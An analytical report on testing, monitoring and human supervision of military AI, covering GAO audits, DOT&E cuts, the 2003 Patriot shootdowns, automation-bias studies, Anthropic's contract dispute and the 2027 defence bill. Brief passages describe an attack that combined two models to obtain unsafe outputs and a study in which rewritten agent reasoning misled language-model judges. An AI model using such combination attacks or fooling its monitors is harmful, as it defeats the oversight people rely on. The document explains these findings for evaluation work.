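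Long chains of steps turn small error rates into large ones. If each step of a 50-step plan has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. For the whole plan to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 1,000 times. As Richard and colleagues stress, a real agent's steps are not independent. An early mistake can cause several later ones, but the agent may also catch a mistake and correct it. The actual success rate could therefore be above or below 60 per cent, and testers have to run whole chains to measure it.

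Composability fails when parts that work separately do not work together. The three subagents might each return a good plan for supplies, strikes or collection, but assume different dates or positions for the same units. Separate tests of the subagents cannot reveal this clash, because it appears only when the planner combines their work. Staff officers used to have a chance of catching such clashes because they had to talk to each other. Richard and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. The attacker chose that combination to cause harm, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a military planner would fail, but the experiment shows that tests of single models can miss a serious fault.

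Richard and colleagues did not assess ways of restoring supervisability, which depends on studies of human operators, and they call this the largest gap. They ran no experiments, and inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of test methods and agents. Classified programmes may have better methods than the public documents describe, and testers may have informal methods that nobody has written down. The argument is strongest on memory, because a trial that starts with an empty memory cannot sample what the system will do after six months of use. Measuring how much reliability an agent loses in that time would take experiments.

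### Claims that testers might still support

A broad claim such as "the planner is reliable" has too little support in the public record, Richard and colleagues conclude. They think testers could support narrower claims once the methods mature, and they set out ten. Four approaches are central:

- **A limited role.** Developers of self-driving cars declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, and test it against that declaration. A military planner could have a similar declared role. But road conditions are fairly stable, while an enemy will try to push the planner outside its declared limits.
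- **Judging every step.** An acceptable final plan can hide an unsafe action on the way to it, so testers would check the whole sequence. A language model can do much of the reading, but such judges are easy to mislead. In one study cited in the paper, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use these judges for exploration and triage, not for certification.
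- **Rules that software enforces.** A checker can block an action before the agent carries it out, for example an order to move a unit without authorisation. This works only for rules that somebody can state exactly, and a commander's intent is seldom one of them.
- **A measured spread of results.** Testers run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and claim that the results stay within a stated range. A good average can still hide severe instability on particular tasks.

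For memory, the paper suggests keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested. Testers would occasionally feed a sample of live inputs to both the copy and the system in service, and measure how much their outputs differed. This avoids the worst problem of monitoring in combat, because nobody needs to know the correct answer. But it shows only that the behaviour has changed, and someone still has to judge whether the change is for the worse. It also cannot detect a change in the surroundings that misleads both versions in the same way.

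### The official answer is to keep testing

US guidance already calls for more than a single round of tests. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 says that test and evaluation must be "pervasive" throughout development. It calls for involving testers from the start, partly so that they can help write testable requirements. It also supports "continuous validation" of fielded learning systems. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has test strategy frameworks with four focus areas, including the integration of AI into larger systems. DOT&E's 2023 strategy plan aims both to "test the way we fight" and to deliver working weapons faster.

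Richard and colleagues would add staged fielding, in which a force widens a system's use step by step as evidence comes in. They would also set conditions under which test evidence expires, and make a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The evidence for the drone might expire after six months, or sooner if the drone moved to a new region or was retrained. The Pentagon could keep small updates from stopping the whole fleet by copying the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers agree a limited range of changes in advance.

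But the guidebook is only guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that test guidance is generally optional, whereas policy is binding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's binding policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting feedback from users throughout. The policies for software and for urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier" of faster programmes, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not, and neither did the strategy and test documents GAO checked for selected weapon programmes.

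GAO examined weapons in general and made no separate finding about AI, but its results apply directly to the imagined drone. If the Pentagon bought the drone as a major weapon, no policy would firmly require testers to be involved early. If it bought the network separately as software, the gaps that Lugo and Davis found on retraining and drift would apply. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

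### What officials said about ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, looked at AI projects directly. They included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. GAO surveyed officials in 10 parts of the department about one project each. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported three of the results:

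- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memorandum that cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six who had identified risks may be more reassuring, since a team that finds no risks may not have looked hard. The other two answers are more worrying. If the requirements omit monitoring or reliability, a project can pass every test without anyone checking for it. An official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen is unlikely to have a plan for recording a baseline.

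Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, gave NPR two reasons for caution. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan might not yet exist, and the tenets come from a memorandum and are not binding. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that the other seven officials expected monitoring, and that GAO warned that 10 cases cannot show how common the problems are. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. The survey ran from June to August 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that put more emphasis on speed, so the answers may not describe current practice.

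The Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include testing and monitoring, should help such projects, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. A council for resolving responsible-AI problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, EconoTimes reported. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had during that period. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staffing problem, but by 22 October 2026 it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR.

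### Cuts to the independent test office

Testing a system throughout its life takes more work than testing it once. If only a tenth of the 378 projects needed a retest every three months, there would be about 150 retests a year. The services would carry out most of them, with DOT&E as the main independent check on the operational retests.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO. In November 2025 he ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, as part of an effort to field urgently needed weapons faster. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

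GAO's evidence supports part of that complaint. Weapon programmes often blame delays on problems that emerge in testing, and GAO agrees that late, reactive testing does little to speed up development. But GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it usually exposes plans that were unrealistic from the start. Less oversight would remove some paperwork and waiting, but the faults would remain for troops to find in service. GAO proposed involving testers earlier, which requires testers with time to spare. GAO finished its draft before the November order and did not assess the order's effects.

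The law still requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major defence programmes. That requirement covers a large new aircraft more reliably than a small drone or a set of software agents, which may never become a major programme. For those systems, the decision to retest more likely rests with the service or office that wants to keep using them.

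## Whether human judgment can make up for missing test evidence

Even when tests leave doubt about how a weapon will behave, a person can choose where to use it and may be able to stop it when it goes wrong. US policy relies on both. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service explains the standard as human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. Suppose a software update lets the imagined drone attack on its own, and a commander sends it to destroy any tank it finds in one valley between dawn and noon. That order can satisfy the standard even if nobody sees the tanks before the drone fires.

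### What "appropriate" leaves open

In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government defended the flexible wording by arguing that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Naval defence is the clearest example. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers 25 kilometres in 25 seconds. If the ship's radar needs eight seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs ten to reach the missile, an operator has at most seven seconds to decide. If the operator had to approve every shot, the ship could be lost. Requiring approval would also protect few civilians, since little else at sea flies like such a missile.

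The drawback of this flexibility is that the standard has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Testers can measure whether an operator notices a false target within five seconds, but somebody has to set a criterion before they can measure whether the operator's judgment was "appropriate". Many critics prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which states have not agreed how to define either.

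A recent bill shows how hard it is to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which divides the phrase into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate to high risk. The definition sorts weapons by risk but doesn't set out what a commander or operator must do at either level.

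### Why judgment depends on testing

The main objection to relying on a commander's judgment has four steps:

1. To decide responsibly where and when to use a weapon, a commander needs a sound expectation of what it will do there.
2. For a learning-enabled weapon, that expectation comes largely from tests, because nobody can read the network's behaviour off its weights.
3. If the tests were few or unlike the place of use, the expectation is poorly founded.
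4. The commander's decision is then poorly founded too, however careful the commander is.

The first step is also a legal matter, because the law of war requires commanders to weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage. Suppose 10,000 civilian vehicles will come into the drone's view. If the drone made no errors in 3,000 comparable trial sightings, the commander can plan for at most about ten wrong attacks, with 95 per cent confidence. If it made none in 300, the limit is about 100. The drone's true error rate may be the same in both cases, but a commander could reasonably approve the mission in the first and refuse it in the second.

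The fourth step is too strong. People often make sound decisions under uncertainty, and a commander who knows that the evidence is thin can assume the worse figure or send the drone only where there are no civilian vehicles. The danger is greater when the commander doesn't know how thin the evidence is, as when a report gives an average score but leaves out the conditions in which the system is brittle. The argument is therefore much stronger against broad uses of a poorly tested weapon than against all uses of it.

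### Whether an operator can catch the errors

People often argue that an operator can watch the system and stop its mistakes. To do this, the operator needs time to look, some information that the network lacks, and a working way to intervene. For example, if ten of every 100 targets the system marks are wrong and an operator who has all three rejects eight of those ten, only two wrong targets lead to an attack.

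People are also poor at spotting rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

If operators behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the network improves. For example, cutting wrong marks from 50 in 100 to one in 100 would reduce undetected errors from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 marks. That is a large improvement, but 0.3 is about four times the 0.07 that a planner would predict by assuming that the operator still missed only 7 per cent of errors.

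Testers therefore have to measure the operator and machine together. To estimate the share of machine errors that an operator catches to within ten percentage points, they need about 60 errors if the true share is near 80 per cent. A network that is wrong once in 1,000 marks would produce that many only after about 60,000 marks. Testers can plant errors instead, but operators who meet one every few minutes will probably be more alert than a crew that has seen none for a week. A realistic test needs long, dull shifts with few planted errors, and many crews to provide enough data.

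### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is the best-documented case of human supervision failing in war. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. An American F-16 pilot also fired on a Patriot radar, causing no casualties. Patriot was automated but did not use machine learning. Engineers had written the rules it used to classify aircraft and missiles.

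The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found much to praise. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that came within its responsibility, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. But the board found three shortcomings:

- **Identification.** The electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves performed badly. Exercises had exposed this before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
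- **Awareness.** Patriot units lacked a good shared picture of the aircraft around them.
- **Operation.** Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That suited the heavy missile attacks for which engineers had designed it.

The war was very different from that design case. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, two million such opportunities would lead to two shootdowns on average. Showing in advance that the rate was below one in a million would have required three million trials without an error.

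The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was qualified and had the authority to hold fire, but a British Ministry of Defence inquiry (2004) shows the limits on their judgment in practice. Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for that class were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats, with little on false alarms, and their unit's communications equipment had not arrived.

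The Patriot case bears on human supervision, though it is not evidence of how often neural networks fail, and a well-trained network might even have recognised the Tornado. The crew had little time to decide, a convincing display, training that encouraged trust, and a war unlike the one the designers had in mind. The crew of a learning-enabled weapon can face all four problems. Investigators of such a weapon would also lose an advantage that Patriot's investigators had, since they could not read the faulty rule and tighten it. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, and noted that this would mean changing the software, displays and training.

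### Experiments with AI advice

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments with more than 500 people in all. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked by a symbol as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, identified it from memory and decided whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot gave its own opinion, which was random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their choice in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

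The participants were students and online volunteers, and the task was designed to leave them unsure. Trained soldiers with a clear view would probably defer less often. Deferring was also not irrational in itself, since a real targeting aid should be more accurate than a guess. The result is worrying because participants gave so much weight to advice without evidence that it was accurate.

Knowledge of AI may reduce over-reliance on it, though not steadily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some conditions with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short familiarisation course could therefore lead a crew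 to trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. The participants were members of the public, so an armed force would need to repeat the test with its own crews and equipment.

### Limits on where and how a weapon is used

Since supervision is unreliable, several organisations propose limiting the weapon's task in advance. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recommends combining controls on the weapon's use, its environment and how people work with it.

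| Limit | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Testers have fewer kinds of object to cover | The system may still mistake something else for a permitted target |
| Duration | The surroundings have less time to change | A system can make many errors in an hour |
| Area | Testers can sample the terrain in question | Traffic, weather and enemy tactics still vary |
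| Keeping civilians out | Errors do less harm | Commanders often cannot do this in towns |
| Supervision | An operator may catch errors that tests missed | Time is short and operators rely too much on the system |

The limits on area and duration are the most useful, because software can enforce them and engineers can verify that software by conventional means. If the flight computer keeps the drone inside the valley, the commander doesn't have to rely on the neural network to do so. These limits also reduce the drone's military usefulness the most, since it can't follow tanks into the next valley.

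The ICRC went further in 2021 and called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, with limits on the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon would be unlawful to use without good evidence that its effects were predictable. But "sufficiently", like "sufficient confidence" in the US directive, does not specify how much evidence is enough. The three kinds of test that Afina and Mannsperger set out for UNIDIR suggest what evidence states would have to ask for. A treaty would still need a way to settle the amount required, and to check that a weapon meets that standard without exposing secret test results.

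States have discussed such rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate tied to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee in November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons was in force by 5 December 2026. Any treaty would take more time to negotiate and ratify, and would bind only the states that joined.

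### The argument for fielding sooner

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth asked the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". There is a serious case for this view. While testers run more trials, troops keep using older weapons that also make mistakes, and an opponent may field its own system. Combat also exposes systems to conditions that test ranges lack, such as the enemy's real decoys and the actual weather. If engineers can correct a drone every week using data from the previous week's flights, a year of use may improve it more than a year of trials.

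Whether Hegseth's comparison holds must depend on the weapon. For an interceptor that protects a ship, waiting could well be riskier than fielding it quickly. For a drone over a town, nobody can tell which is riskier without testing to estimate how often it would attack the wrong vehicle. And a force that fields weapons quickly but doesn't monitor them would not learn from their errors.

In February 2026, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warned that large language models were not ready for national security settings, and particularly not for fully autonomous weapons. He is not opposed to military AI, having led Project Maven and later the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

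In the June letter released by his office (2026), Senator Gallego asked how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the recommendations of AI decision aids. He also asked whether opponents might deliberately cause accidents. If an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, that ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces. Tests that measure the weapon's error rate without an enemy trying to trick it would reveal little about that risk.

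### Anthropic's refusal

The argument over speed became a contract dispute in early 2026. Liang reports that in January Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reliability as the main reason for refusing to supply models for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. But he considered current frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put troops and civilians at risk. He also said that such weapons needed safeguards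 that did not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that it wanted the model for all lawful purposes. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Since both sides said they had no immediate plans for such weapons, the dispute was largely over who decides when a model is reliable enough.

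Anthropic knows its models' failures better than most outsiders do, which gives its judgment some weight. But the statement contained no failure rates, and a general-purpose language model is very different from a small network that recognises tanks. The reliability argument therefore applies to putting frontier models in charge of weapons, not to narrower systems, which need to be judged on their own tests. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier.

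### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could settle some of this by law. The defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add detail to it. It would also require designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", wording that comes from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). According to Liang, the committee's text would require:

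- supervision by human operators, with a means to intervene or terminate and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- testing in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, for which DOT&E would be responsible
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records and the repository may be the most valuable parts. Investigators need the records to determine whether the network marked something wrongly or the operator made a bad decision, and near misses provide evidence of errors without anyone dying. The testing duty is more doubtful, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

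The committee's text largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, which has some additional provisions. The bill would apply the testing duty however a weapon was procured, so a small drone could no longer fall outside the duty just because it never became a major programme. Each approval would expire after three years. But the bill would exempt operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other materiel, and the exemption appears to cover the testing duty. Patriot would seem to qualify in the role it was designed for. The directive's own testing rules would still apply to such weapons unless the Pentagon changed those rules.

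A rival proposal by Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, covers uncrewed weapons that lose communications and can no longer be supervised. Such a weapon could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. This would remove one of the main military reasons for autonomy, which is to keep a drone useful after the enemy has jammed its link.

The House Armed Services Committee's less detailed version would tell the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the specifics to the department. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier. The main objection in both chambers was to the war in Iran, not to the rules on AI.

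By early December, negotiators were close to a combined text. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Congress might release the package that week. It was still unclear whether the package would keep the Senate's requirements on autonomous weapons.
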